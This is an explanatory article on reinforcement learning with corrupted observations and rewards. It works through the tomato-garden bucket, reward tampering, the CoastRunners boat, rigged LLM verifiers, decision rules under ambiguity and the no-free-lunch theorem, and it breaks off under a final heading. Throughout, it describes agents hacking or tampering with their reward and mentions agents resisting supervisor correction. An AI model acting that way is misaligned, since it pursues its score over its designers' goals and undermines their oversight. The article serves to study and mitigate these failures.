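# Choosing robust policies in reinforcement learning when observations or rewards may be corrupted

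## True reward, observed reward and the ways they come apart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and its learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs and robots, and it is now central to teaching large language models to reason.

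A reinforcement learning agent relies on sensor readings, which describe its surroundings, and a reward, which scores its behaviour. Both can be wrong. Dirt on a camera lens can hide an obstacle, a bug in the scoring program can award points for nothing, or the agent can find an action that improves the readings without changing the world. An agent that maximises the score will then get very good at the wrong thing. Research on corrupted signals is about how an agent, or its designer, can choose behaviour that serves the intended goal whether or not the readings and the score are reliable.

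### The basic terms

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the review *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), it has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward function. The *state* is the actual condition of the environment at a given moment. In a garden, for example, it could be where the gardener stands and which plants are dry. An *action* is a move the agent can make. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that earlier events don't change those probabilities. The reward function assigns a number to what happens.

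A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent has seen to what it does next. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in a run, and the standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms discount later rewards, giving them less weight in the sum. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

In a plain MDP the agent sees the state directly, but real agents rarely do. In a *partially observable* MDP the agent receives only an *observation*, which depends on the state but may be incomplete or wrong, so a good policy often has to infer the state from everything the agent has seen so far. The textbook version of this model still assumes that the reward the agent observes is correct.

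*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of reward. The *true reward* measures how well the agent serves its designer's intended goal, and the agent may never see it. The *observed reward* is the number the agent receives and learns from. A corruption function turns true rewards into observed ones, and an MDP with this addition is called a corrupt reward MDP.

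Performance then has to be measured in a way that corruption cannot affect. The usual measure is *regret*, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy that someone with full knowledge of the environment could have chosen. The agent cannot compute its own regret because that requires knowing the true reward. An analyst can use regret to evaluate a policy, and can also consider its worst regret across all the environments the agent might be in.

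### The tomato garden

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid environments, each at most ten cells by ten, for testing whether learning agents behave safely. One, based on a suggestion by Toby Ord, is a tomato garden. The agent moves one cell at a time and waters a tomato by stepping onto its cell. At every step, each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward at each step depends on how many tomatoes *look* watered. While the agent is in a particular cell near the plants, it has a bucket over its head and every tomato looks watered, but the real plants continue to dry out.

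Besides the reward, the designers compute a performance function, which counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. It is hidden from the agent and serves as the true reward.

In DeepMind's *ai_safety_gridworlds*, the code that accompanies the paper, the garden has 13 tomatoes, eight of them watered at the start. The agent receives 0.02 points per step for each tomato that looks watered, and an episode lasts 100 steps. While the agent is in the bucket, the program draws a watered tomato on each of the 28 floor cells, including those where nothing grows. The observed reward is then 28 × 0.02 = 0.56 per step, or 56 for an episode spent entirely in the bucket. Outside the bucket, the agent could earn at most 13 × 0.02 = 0.26 per step, even if no tomato ever dried out.

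Drying lowers the practical ceiling further. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which adapts the gridworlds for language models, estimates from the 2017 results that the highest attainable return is about 55 in observed reward and about 15 in true reward. An agent under the bucket waters nothing, so its true return comes only from the eight plants that started wet. This is about 3 points at the drying rate in the released code (5%, not the paper's 3%). The bucket policy therefore looks 40 points better than careful gardening but earns 12 points less true reward, a regret of about 12.

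Switching from gardening to the bucket also fits the definition of *reward hacking* in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026). The paper uses the term for a change of policy that raises the expected return in observed reward and lowers it in intended reward.

Leike and colleagues trained two of the leading algorithms of 2017 in this garden. A2C learns only from what its current policy does, while Rainbow also learns from a store of past experience. The team trained each for a million steps from each of 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C's training was unstable. Both agents learned to collect high observed reward by modifying their observations, but they left the tomatoes to dry and scored poorly on the hidden measure. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm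 has any mechanism for noticing that observed and true reward differ. Getting the agents to maximise observed reward well took a good deal of tuning, so using the bucket was a sign that training had succeeded.

Opryshko and colleagues later trained agents in a version of the garden with no bucket, where watering plants was the only way to earn reward, and then put the bucket back. The agent using DDQN, a standard algorithm, still ended up hacking the reward. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was just a quirk of old algorithms that never learned to water the plants properly.

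### Where corruption can enter

In the garden example, the agent sees the same false reading that the reward function counts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) models these two inputs as separate observations, and also allows the reward function itself to go wrong. Corruption can therefore enter in three places: the agent's view of the state, the input to the reward function, and the reward number.

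If mud covers the gardener's eyes but a separate overhead camera still counts the wet plants correctly, the agent's observations are corrupted but its reward is not. The agent will walk to the wrong tiles and its reward will drop, so ordinary learning favours any action that clears the mud. Leike and colleagues make the general point that an agent earns more reward by overcoming an obstacle of this kind, whereas a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault.

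The *input to the reward function* can be false even when the function itself works exactly as written. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. They call it tampering when the agent itself changes how its observations relate to task-relevant features of the world, beyond the range the designer intended. Turning its head to change its view is within that range, but holding a picture in front of its camera is tampering, even though the camera accurately shows what is in front of it.

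The reward number can also be wrong when the agent's other observations are accurate. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a particular sequence of moves run arbitrary code, and a capable agent could use it to write its own score. Rats did something similar in experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954. They had an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, became addicted to pressing the button that stimulated it, and forgot to eat. An agent doesn't need to be cunning to corrupt its reward. In the 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

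Sharing a sensor between the agent and the reward function offers some protection against tampering, because an agent that interferes with the sensor also loses information it may need to earn reward later. With separate sensors, the agent can corrupt the reward function's sensor and still navigate by its own, so Everitt and colleagues expect a stronger incentive to tamper. But a shared sensor protects only to the extent that the agent needs the information. It offers little protection in the tomato garden, where the agent can stand still in the bucket without seeing anything.

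### The boat race: a working sensor and a wrong rule

Observed reward can mislead even when every sensor works. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a well-known example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would track progress in the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

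The agent hit real targets, and the game counted them correctly. The mistake was to reward hitting targets at all. DeepMind (2020) classes the points as a shaping reward (a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn) that changed which policy was best.

Whether this counts as corruption depends on the definition. It does under the 2017 definition of Everitt and colleagues, which requires only that the observed reward differ from the true reward. In the lagoon, the observed reward is high and the true reward is nil. Their later work on tampering excludes such cases because the boat never interferes with the process that produces its reward. The broad definition is convenient for proving impossibility results, but the narrower one is more useful for choosing a remedy. A second camera might reveal the bucket, but one over the lagoon would only show the boat hitting its targets.

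### Random noise and systematic error

The harm a false signal does depends largely on whether the agent can steer towards it. Suppose that at each step the garden's counter reads one tomato too many or one too few, with equal chance. Over 100 steps these errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.2 points in a return of around 15. They also affect every policy alike, so on average they do not change which policy scores highest.

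The bucket adds at least 15 phantom tomatoes at every step, which raises the observed return of only one policy by at least 0.30 points per step, or 30 over the episode. More data makes the agent's estimate of that policy's observed return more precise, but no closer to the true return. Everitt and colleagues therefore regard corruption as a harder problem than noise, which most reinforcement learning methods allow for, because corruption can make the observed reward a *biased* estimate of the true one.

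Some of the clearest measurements come from language models. There a checking program, the verifier, gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, call a verifier's error random if it depends on nothing except whether the answer was right. They call it systematic if it depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Write ρ⁺ for the chance that a wrong answer passes and ρ⁻ for the chance that a right one fails. With random errors, the gap in expected reward between right and wrong answers is

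1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If the verifier flips 40% of all rewards, a right answer earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.2, but right answers still earn more.

Models can learn from a gap that small. In one experiment in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Averaging is often reliable, but it isn't guaranteed to work. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed at 30% flips, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

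Systematic errors behave differently. In a study covered by the survey, Egashira and colleagues rigged a verifier for arithmetic problems so that it accepted a wrong answer if the response contained the word "python". The model solved 85.6% of problems at the first attempt with a clean verifier and 0.6% with the rigged one. When they made a trigger work only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because the advantage was too small. These results suggest that how much reward an error brings and how easily the agent can reach it matter more than how common the error is at the start.

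The agent gets observed reward every time it visits the bucket, which is at most eight steps from where it starts. Even if it looks again, the agent can't tell whether the tomatoes are really watered, since, as Leike and colleagues point out, an ingenious agent might equally have turned on a sprinkler that waters them all.

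## Choosing a policy when one observation has two explanations

When the gardening agent steps into an unfamiliar cell and every tomato looks watered, it can't tell whether a sprinkler watered them or a bucket is distorting its view. This is a case of *sensor-corruption ambiguity*, where a good outcome and a faulty sensor would produce the same observations. Leike and colleagues concede that their test can seem unfair to the agent for this reason.

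Bayes' rule shows why looking again doesn't help. The odds on a sprinkler after a reading are

odds before the reading × P(reading | sprinkler) / P(reading | bucket).

Both explanations predict the same reading equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and repeating the observation doesn't change the odds. The agent has to rely on its prior beliefs or check some other way. If it can do neither, it needs a way to choose a policy without knowing which explanation is true.

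### The same choice under four rules

Suppose an episode of tending the plants by hand gives a true reward of 6, whatever the cell does. An episode of using the cell gives 10 if the cell is a sprinkler and 0 if it is a bucket. The regret of each choice is the best reward available in the same situation minus the reward from that choice.

| Policy | True reward if sprinkler | True reward if bucket | Regret if sprinkler | Regret if bucket |
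|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tend by hand | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Use the cell | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Use the cell with a 40% chance, otherwise tend | 7.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

An agent that trusts its observed reward sees 10 in the cell either way. It compares 10 with 6 and uses the cell.

An agent that maximises *expected value* needs a probability p that the cell is a sprinkler. Using the cell is worth 10p on average, which beats 6 only if p is above 60%. The threshold depends on the stakes. If the bucket also killed the plants, giving a true reward of −30, the agent would need to be more than 90% sure.

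*Maximin* means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is best. The worst outcome of tending is 6 and the worst outcome of using the cell is 0, so the agent tends. Randomising would not improve on this, because any chance of using the cell lowers the reward in the bucket case.

*Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Between the two pure choices, the agent again tends, since its largest regret is then 4 rather than 6. Randomising does help here. If the agent uses the cell with probability q, its expected regret is 4(1 − q) if the cell is a sprinkler and 6q if it is a bucket. The two are equal at q = 0.4, where both are 2.4. This is an average over the agent's random choices, so in any single episode it may still lose the full 4 or 6, which matters if it can choose only once.

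Caution lowers the agent's score if the sensor was working correctly. An agent that always chooses to tend gives up 4 of the 10 points available from the sprinkler. The randomising agent gives up 2.4 of those 10 points, but if the cell was a bucket, it also loses 2.4 of the 6 points it could have had.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the agent could pay to find out for certain what the cell does. (How a check could establish that is a separate problem.) It would then use a sprinkler and avoid a bucket, for an average of 10p + 6(1 − p). Without the check it gets the larger of 6 and 10p. The difference is the most it should pay:

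- 4p, if p is 60% or less;
- 6(1 − p), if p is above 60%.

A perfect check is worth 1.2 at p = 30% and 0.6 at p = 90%. Its value peaks at 2.4 when p = 60%, the point where the agent is indifferent between its two options.

This is also the smallest worst-case regret in the table. The value of a perfect check is the expected regret of someone who knows p, but not which explanation is true, and chooses the best policy for that p. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) prove that for a finite set of possible environments, the largest such regret over all values of p equals the minimax regret, which is why the two values match. They also warn that a policy which is best at the worst p need not be the minimax policy. At 60%, tending and using the cell are equally good on average, but only the 40% mixture keeps regret down to 2.4 in both cases.

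Real checks make mistakes. At p = 60%, a check that is right 80% of the time is worth 1.44. At p = 90%, the same check is worth nothing, because even a "bucket" result would only lower the probability of a sprinkler to about 69%, and the agent would still use the cell.

### Where the probability would come from

The argument for maximizing expected value is that no other rule earns more on average if p is right. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows that an agent who cares only about the average needs only the probabilities of the possible states from its observations. Those probabilities are hard to obtain.

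One source of the probability is experience. Simeone's condition for acting on a predictor's probabilities is that they are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. A calibrated predictor can still be uninformative. If 70% of such cells in past gardens were sprinklers, an agent that assumes 70% every time is calibrated, and using the cell will earn it 7 on average instead of 6. But somebody had to find out what those past cells were, and such a record is little help with new kinds of fault, or with faults that a learning agent is more likely to encounter because they produce high rewards.

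Without a record, the agent could give every possibility the same probability, a principle that Peres (2021) traces to Laplace. At 50% the cell is worth 5 and the agent tends. But this choice depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If it counts a sprinkler fed from the mains and a sprinkler fed from a tank as two possibilities, the probability of a sprinkler rises to 67% and the agent uses the cell.

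Kleine Buening and colleagues study a third approach, in which the agent prepares for the least favourable prior, which in the table is 60% rather than 50%. They generated sets of 16 small random environments and compared the minimax policy with the policy that is best when all 16 are equally likely. By definition, the minimax policy's worst-case regret could not be higher, but the experiment showed that it was much lower.

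### How maximin can freeze an agent

Maximin needs no probabilities. Peres defends it because it is simple to compute and matches a common intuition that people should be prudent when they decide for others. That intuition applies to a gardening agent, which decides for the person who wants the tomatoes.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that the principle leads to absurd decisions. In the garden example, suppose standing still is worth 1 for certain, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the watering can holds weedkiller, which would make tending worth 0. Tending now has a worst case of 0, so the agent stands still. The tiny probability makes no difference because a maximin choice depends only on the worst case.

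Maximin has a different problem when every action fails under one hypothesis, because all the actions then have the same worst case. If the water may be off, for example, tending and using the cell would both be worth 0 in that case, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Kleine Buening and colleagues make this objection in general form. They use regret because an opponent free to choose the environment could set all rewards to zero.

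The problem also occurs in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. One version applied maximin to training by using an automated adversary that stored training mazes and favoured those where the agent scored lowest. For most training mixes, about 80% of the stored mazes had no route to the cheese, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes. The agents did badly everywhere, even in ordinary mazes. The team attributes this to the agents hardly ever receiving a reward to learn from.

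Simeone describes a milder form of the rule, in which the agent first draws up a set of states that contains the true one with at least, say, 95% probability, and then applies maximin within that set. The set excludes the weedkiller. It also excludes the bucket if the bucket's probability is below 5%, and the agent then uses the cell. Simeone proves that, if the set is chosen well, this is the best policy for an agent that wants the highest reward it can count on with 95% probability. The milder rule uses probabilities again, but only to decide which possibilities to leave out.

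### Regret and the list of hypotheses

Minimizing worst-case regret works better in both examples. If the water is off, every policy has zero regret, so that hypothesis doesn't affect the choice. If the weedkiller hypothesis is included, standing still could have a regret of 9 points (if the cell was a sprinkler), while tending has a regret of at most 4, so the agent keeps tending.

In the maze experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that favours mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner got nearly as much reward in training as going to the cheese. They prove that if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough, a policy that just goes to the corner can count as nearly optimal under ordinary training. That policy would not be nearly optimal under minimax regret, because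 the adversary would concentrate on the mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

Experiments with trained agents mostly confirmed this. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% did. The strongest of them, which was given the exact best score for each maze, succeeded at every non-zero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. Methods that had to estimate the best score from experience were less reliable, and in a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

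Two conditions limit how far this result applies to the bucket. The theorem covers only the mazes on the list, and if the adversary can neither sample nor build a maze with the cheese elsewhere, training cannot include one. The researchers also assume that the reward is correct in the rare mazes. To meet both conditions in the garden, training would have to include buckets and use a reward that counts the plants that are actually wet. The experiments support using regret to choose training environments, but they do not show what to do when the reward itself is wrong.

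A far-fetched hypothesis can also distort decisions based on regret if it involves a large reward. If the cell might also start an irrigation system worth 30, tending now risks a regret of 24, while using the cell still risks only 6. An agent that minimises worst-case regret and must make a pure choice would therefore use the cell, even though it may be a bucket. If the agent can randomise, it uses the cell 80% of the time. Someone has to decide which hypotheses to consider, and Everitt and colleagues proved that no policy can guarantee low regret if every conceivable corruption is included.

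### Foragers that doubt their senses

The simulations in *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) give some idea of how much these differences matter. Each places 50 agents in a square world with 150 pieces of food and 20 stationary predators. An agent dies if it touches a predator or runs out of energy. Each agent sees a label, "food" or "predator", that is wrong with a set probability, along with a second noisy signal. It combines the two to estimate the probability that the object in front of it is food.

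Szczecina compared three fixed policies:

- A *blind* agent approaches anything that is more likely to be food than a predator.
- A *sceptical* agent acts only when it is at least 65% sure.
- A *verifying* agent that is less than 65% sure stops and spends energy on a more accurate reading before it decides.

Episodes lasted up to 750 steps, with 20 random seeds for each policy and noise level. When at most 10% of labels were wrong, all three kinds of agent survived for about 700 steps. Blind agents survived for about 650 steps when 20% of labels were wrong, but only 200 at 50%. Survival times fell more slowly for the other two kinds, and the verifying agents lived longest. In a second experiment, predators were mislabelled as food at 1.5 times the basic error rate. The sceptical agents then did little better than the blind ones at the highest noise level. Verifying agents starved more often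 as noise rose, because checking took time and energy, but they ate more on average because they lived longer.

The blind agents did badly partly because they ignored the stakes. They used a probability threshold of 50% even though one kind of mistake was fatal. An agent maximising expected value would have set the threshold much higher, as in the garden with the −30 bucket. Verification worked because a second look gave new and more accurate evidence. Under a bucket, a second look gives the same false reading as the first, so verification would help there only if the check didn't depend on the same faulty view.

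Szczecina concludes that no policy is best at every noise level, though the verifying agents were never clearly worse on survival. The argument for the blind policy at low noise is that it is simpler and has no overhead.

### Infra-Bayesian agents and a trapped arm

An agent can also combine maximin and expected value, as in infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020. The agent averages over possibilities when it has grounds for assigning them probabilities, and assumes the worst case when it has none (a situation known as Knightian uncertainty).

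Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working version, for simple problems in which the agent's choices don't change the state. The agent holds a set of evaluators. Each one assigns a plan with return f the value

λ × E[f] + b,

where E is the average under one probability distribution, λ is a weight and b is an offset. The agent takes the lowest value in the set and chooses the plan for which that value is highest. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent moves the value they would have had into b. This keeps it from abandoning, halfway through, a plan that was the best one at the start. With only one evaluator, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian.

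The main experiment is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose rewards are unknown. One arm gives 1 point 70% of the time, and the other does so 30% of the time. In a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one, the 70% arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The reported regrets imply that this chance is 1% per pull, over 100 pulls. As with the cell in the garden, the arm that looks best may be the one to avoid. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm gives points more often, but not to whether the world is safe.

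| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Share assumed by the agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian with the right prior. It did far better than a Bayesian whose prior was wrong by a factor of 99, and worst-case reasoning was worthwhile only in that comparison. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was 39.6, almost the most an agent can lose there by refusing the better arm for 100 pulls. The Bayesian occasionally had a catastrophe, but at 1,000 points each and a rate of 1.5%, catastrophes lost it an average of about 15 points per run, well under 39.6.

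A second experiment by the same team is weaker evidence. One arm's chance of paying out could be anything from 30% to 70%, and the other's anything from 40% to 80%. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm and had a lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian agents it was compared with. But each of those Bayesian agents started out certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that treated all the permitted values as equally likely would also have chosen the second arm. An agent using minimax regret would have done the same, so the experiment is a poor way to compare the decision rules.

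### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these agents need a list of hypotheses to start from. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed deriving one from the reward function itself. A designer writes a reward with certain training environments in mind, so the agent should treat what is written as evidence about the true reward, and not as its definition. In their model, the probability that a designer writes a particular reward function is proportional to

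exp(β × the average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training),

where β expresses how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a probability distribution over true rewards. If two candidates would have led to the same behaviour in training, the written reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one to the other.

Suppose the designer had pictured only gardens without a bucket. In those gardens, rewarding tomatoes that look watered leads to the same behaviour as rewarding tomatoes that are watered. The agent would treat both reward functions as possible, and when it found the cell with the bucket, it would have reason to doubt its reward in that cell specifically.

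Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a gridworld where a robot should reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test map was 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about. The robot sampled reward functions from its distribution and planned the path with the highest worst-case reward across them, which is maximin again. It drove into lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

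One variant resembles the bucket example. Two sets of sensors agreed throughout training, but at test time lava looked like the target to one set and like grass to the other. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sets identified. In a harder variant, the robots had no lava sensor, only 50 raw numbers describing each cell. Inverse reward design still helped, but every robot did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that sorted terrain into the three known types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

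Worst-case planning over reward functions needs a reference point, because different reward functions have no common zero. The garden table doesn't show this, but the choice of reference point can decide which policy the planner picks. If the agent scores actions relative to tending, tending scores 0 and using the cell scores +4 or −6, so maximin favours tending. If it scores them relative to using the cell, using the cell scores 0 and tending scores −4 or +6, so maximin favours the cell. If the reference point is the best policy under each hypothesis, maximin becomes minimax regret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results from the average features seen in training. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, also lists comparison with a baseline among the ways to compute a cautious policy.

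The method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps that requirement, along with a practical way to update the prior. The original model also treats the designer's errors as independent, although real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. The robot also avoids anything unfamiliar, whether good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. In the garden, it would pass up the sprinkler, lowering its reward by 4. The researchers expected progress to come from having the robot ask the designer follow-up questions, and in the garden an honest answer would be worth up to 2.4.

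## Why no policy is safe against unrestricted reward corruption

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proved that the problem is unsolvable if the hypotheses include every way the reward could be wrong, because every policy then does badly in some possible world. They also proved that a Bayesian agent can do almost as badly as possible when only two states are corrupt.

### The corrupt reward MDP

In a corrupt reward MDP, the true reward function R gives each state s a number R(s) between 0 and 1. The corruption function C, which can act differently in each state, turns that number into the observed reward:

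observed reward in s = C_s(R(s)).

C_s returns the true reward where the signal is uncorrupted, but in the bucket it returns the same high number whatever the true reward is.

In this model the agent always knows which state it is in, and the corruption function never changes. Both assumptions make its task easier than in the tomato garden, where the bucket also falsifies the agent's view. The agent does not know R or C. It knows only a class of worlds it might be in, and its policy can use everything it has observed so far.

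A policy's *worst-case regret* is the largest regret it has in any world in the class. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over t steps can't exceed t, or 1 per step.

### The mirror-image proof

The *no-free-lunch theorem* for corrupt rewards is named after Wolpert and Macready's 1997 results on search algorithms. It applies when rewards lie on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1 and the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function on that grid. The proof has five steps.

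1. Take any world and build its mirror image. Replace each true reward R(s) with 1 − R(s), and replace the corruption function with one that first turns its input x into 1 − x and then applies the old corruption. The two inversions cancel, since C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)). Every state therefore has the same observed reward in both worlds. The class contains all functions, so it contains the mirror image too.
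2. Because the observations match, any policy, including one that learns, visits the same states with the same probabilities in both worlds. At each step the two true rewards add up to 1. A policy with an expected true return of G in the original world therefore has t − G in the mirror image.
3. Let M be the highest expected true return that any policy can get in the original world, and m the lowest. The policy that gets m there gets t − m in the mirror image, which is the highest return possible in that world.
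4. The policy's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image. These add up to M − m whatever the policy does, so the larger of the two is at least (M − m)/2.
5. Now choose the world where M − m is largest. That difference is the most regret that any policy, however bad, can have anywhere in the class. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the maximum.

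The problem arises even with two cells. Suppose the agent can move freely between cell A, where it observes a reward of 1, and cell B, where it observes 0. These observations may be correct, but the agent would also see them if both were corrupted and the true rewards were 0 in A and 1 in B.

| Share of time in A | Regret per step if the readings are right | Regret per step in the mirror image | Worst case |
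|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The regrets in each row add up to 1, so no split of the agent's time has a worst-case regret below 0.5. More experience doesn't help, because the agent gets the same readings in both worlds. Avoiding the suspicious cell doesn't help either. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with their robot in the shower. If it leaves to bake cakes, the reward for cakes may be the corrupt one.

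### Is a random agent as good as any?

The theorem gives a lower bound on worst-case regret. Policies can still differ above that bound. In the table, staying in A has twice the worst-case regret of an even split. A policy with very high worst-case regret may also do very well in its actual environment.

In their summary, Everitt and colleagues make the stronger claim that without some assumption about the corruption, "no agent can outperform a random agent". This is wrong as a statement about worst-case regret. Suppose the agent has ten actions, nine of which lead to A and one to B. An agent that picks actions at random spends 90% of its time in A, so its worst-case regret is 0.9 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that alternates between A and B.

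The stronger wording does hold for averages if every world is exactly as likely as its mirror image. Each policy's true return then averages t/2, so no policy beats another. But this assumption implies that a reading of 1 is as likely to mean a true reward of 0 as of 1, which would be a strange belief about a sensor someone chose to install.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, repeats the strong reading, which is correct for the game in that paper. A scorekeeper reports what each of two buttons paid. After four accurate rounds, the reports may reverse, either because the payouts swapped or because the scorekeeper began reporting the opposite of every result. Both explanations fit all later reports. Nik Khah then adds one verified record, which shows a single round's real result alongside the scorekeeper's report. This record is enough to tell which explanation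 is right because, under the game's rules, a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round. Without such a rule, a verified reading in one state would provide no information about the next.

Language models given this record used it inconsistently. Qwen2.5-72B caught every lying scorekeeper, but it called an honest one a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed and 58% of the time when the payouts had swapped. Nik Khah relies mainly on the 38% figure because the model answered those same cases perfectly when the prompt stated the answer. These are 2024 models that had to reply with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. Still, they show that giving a model the missing evidence does not ensure that it uses the evidence properly.

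### One mirrored pair is enough

Allowing every corruption in every state sounds extreme, and it is tempting to dismiss the theorem for that reason. But the proof uses only two worlds. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes this explicit with a measure called proportional regret:

(best return − policy's return) / (best return − worst return).

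A policy's loss is the share of the attainable value that it fails to obtain. Reversing the sign of the reward function turns a loss of p into a loss of 1 − p. So if the agent can't learn more about the true reward, and both a function and its negative could be the true reward, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value under one of them, whatever other reward functions are possible.

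Inverting the rewards in only part of the environment still leaves a floor above zero. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) sets up two worlds whose rewards agree in easy situations and differ in hard ones. Suppose 10% of situations are hard, the rewards there are exact opposites (1 in one world and 0 in the other), and the signal is the same in both worlds. The mirror argument then applies only to that 10%, and the floor falls from 0.5 to 0.05 per step. The floor shrinks in proportion to the share of ambiguous situations, so it reaches zero only when no ambiguity remains.

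Turner also describes a way around the bound, which is to let a supervisor correct the agent later. Suppose that after t steps the supervisor can replace the agent's policy with the best one for the true reward, and that the agent can always get back to its starting state within k steps. With a discount factor γ, the proportional regret is then at most

1 − γ^(t + k).

With γ = 0.99, an agent that is corrected after 10 steps and needs 5 more to get back loses at most 14%, whatever the true reward is. Turner admits that this is optimistic, because it assumes a supervisor who can install the right policy and an agent that doesn't resist. The bound also fails when an early move has irreversible effects, for example if plants die while the agent is in the bucket.

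### A few corrupt states in an easy environment

Everitt and colleagues concluded from their theorem that designers should state how they assume observed reward is connected to true reward, because the two have no connection if every corruption is possible. They proposed two such assumptions.

*Limited reward corruption* divides the states into safe and risky ones. No safe state is corrupt, and at most q of the risky states are. A laboratory where engineers have checked the reward signal could count as safe.

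An *easy environment* meets three conditions:

- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can't fall into a trap.
- In every state, it has an action that keeps it there.
- For every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. At least half of them, for example, are worth 0.5 or more.

The third condition rules out environments where the only good state is corrupt and looks worthless. Everitt and colleagues concede that real tasks rarely let an agent stay in any state it chooses, but they included that condition partly because a negative result is stronger if it holds even when the task is easy.

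Together, these assumptions prevent the mirror-image proof from working. If a world has no corruption, every state in its mirror image is corrupt except those with a reward of exactly 0.5. If at most two states could be corrupt, the class would not normally contain that mirror image.

### Why treating reward as evidence still fails

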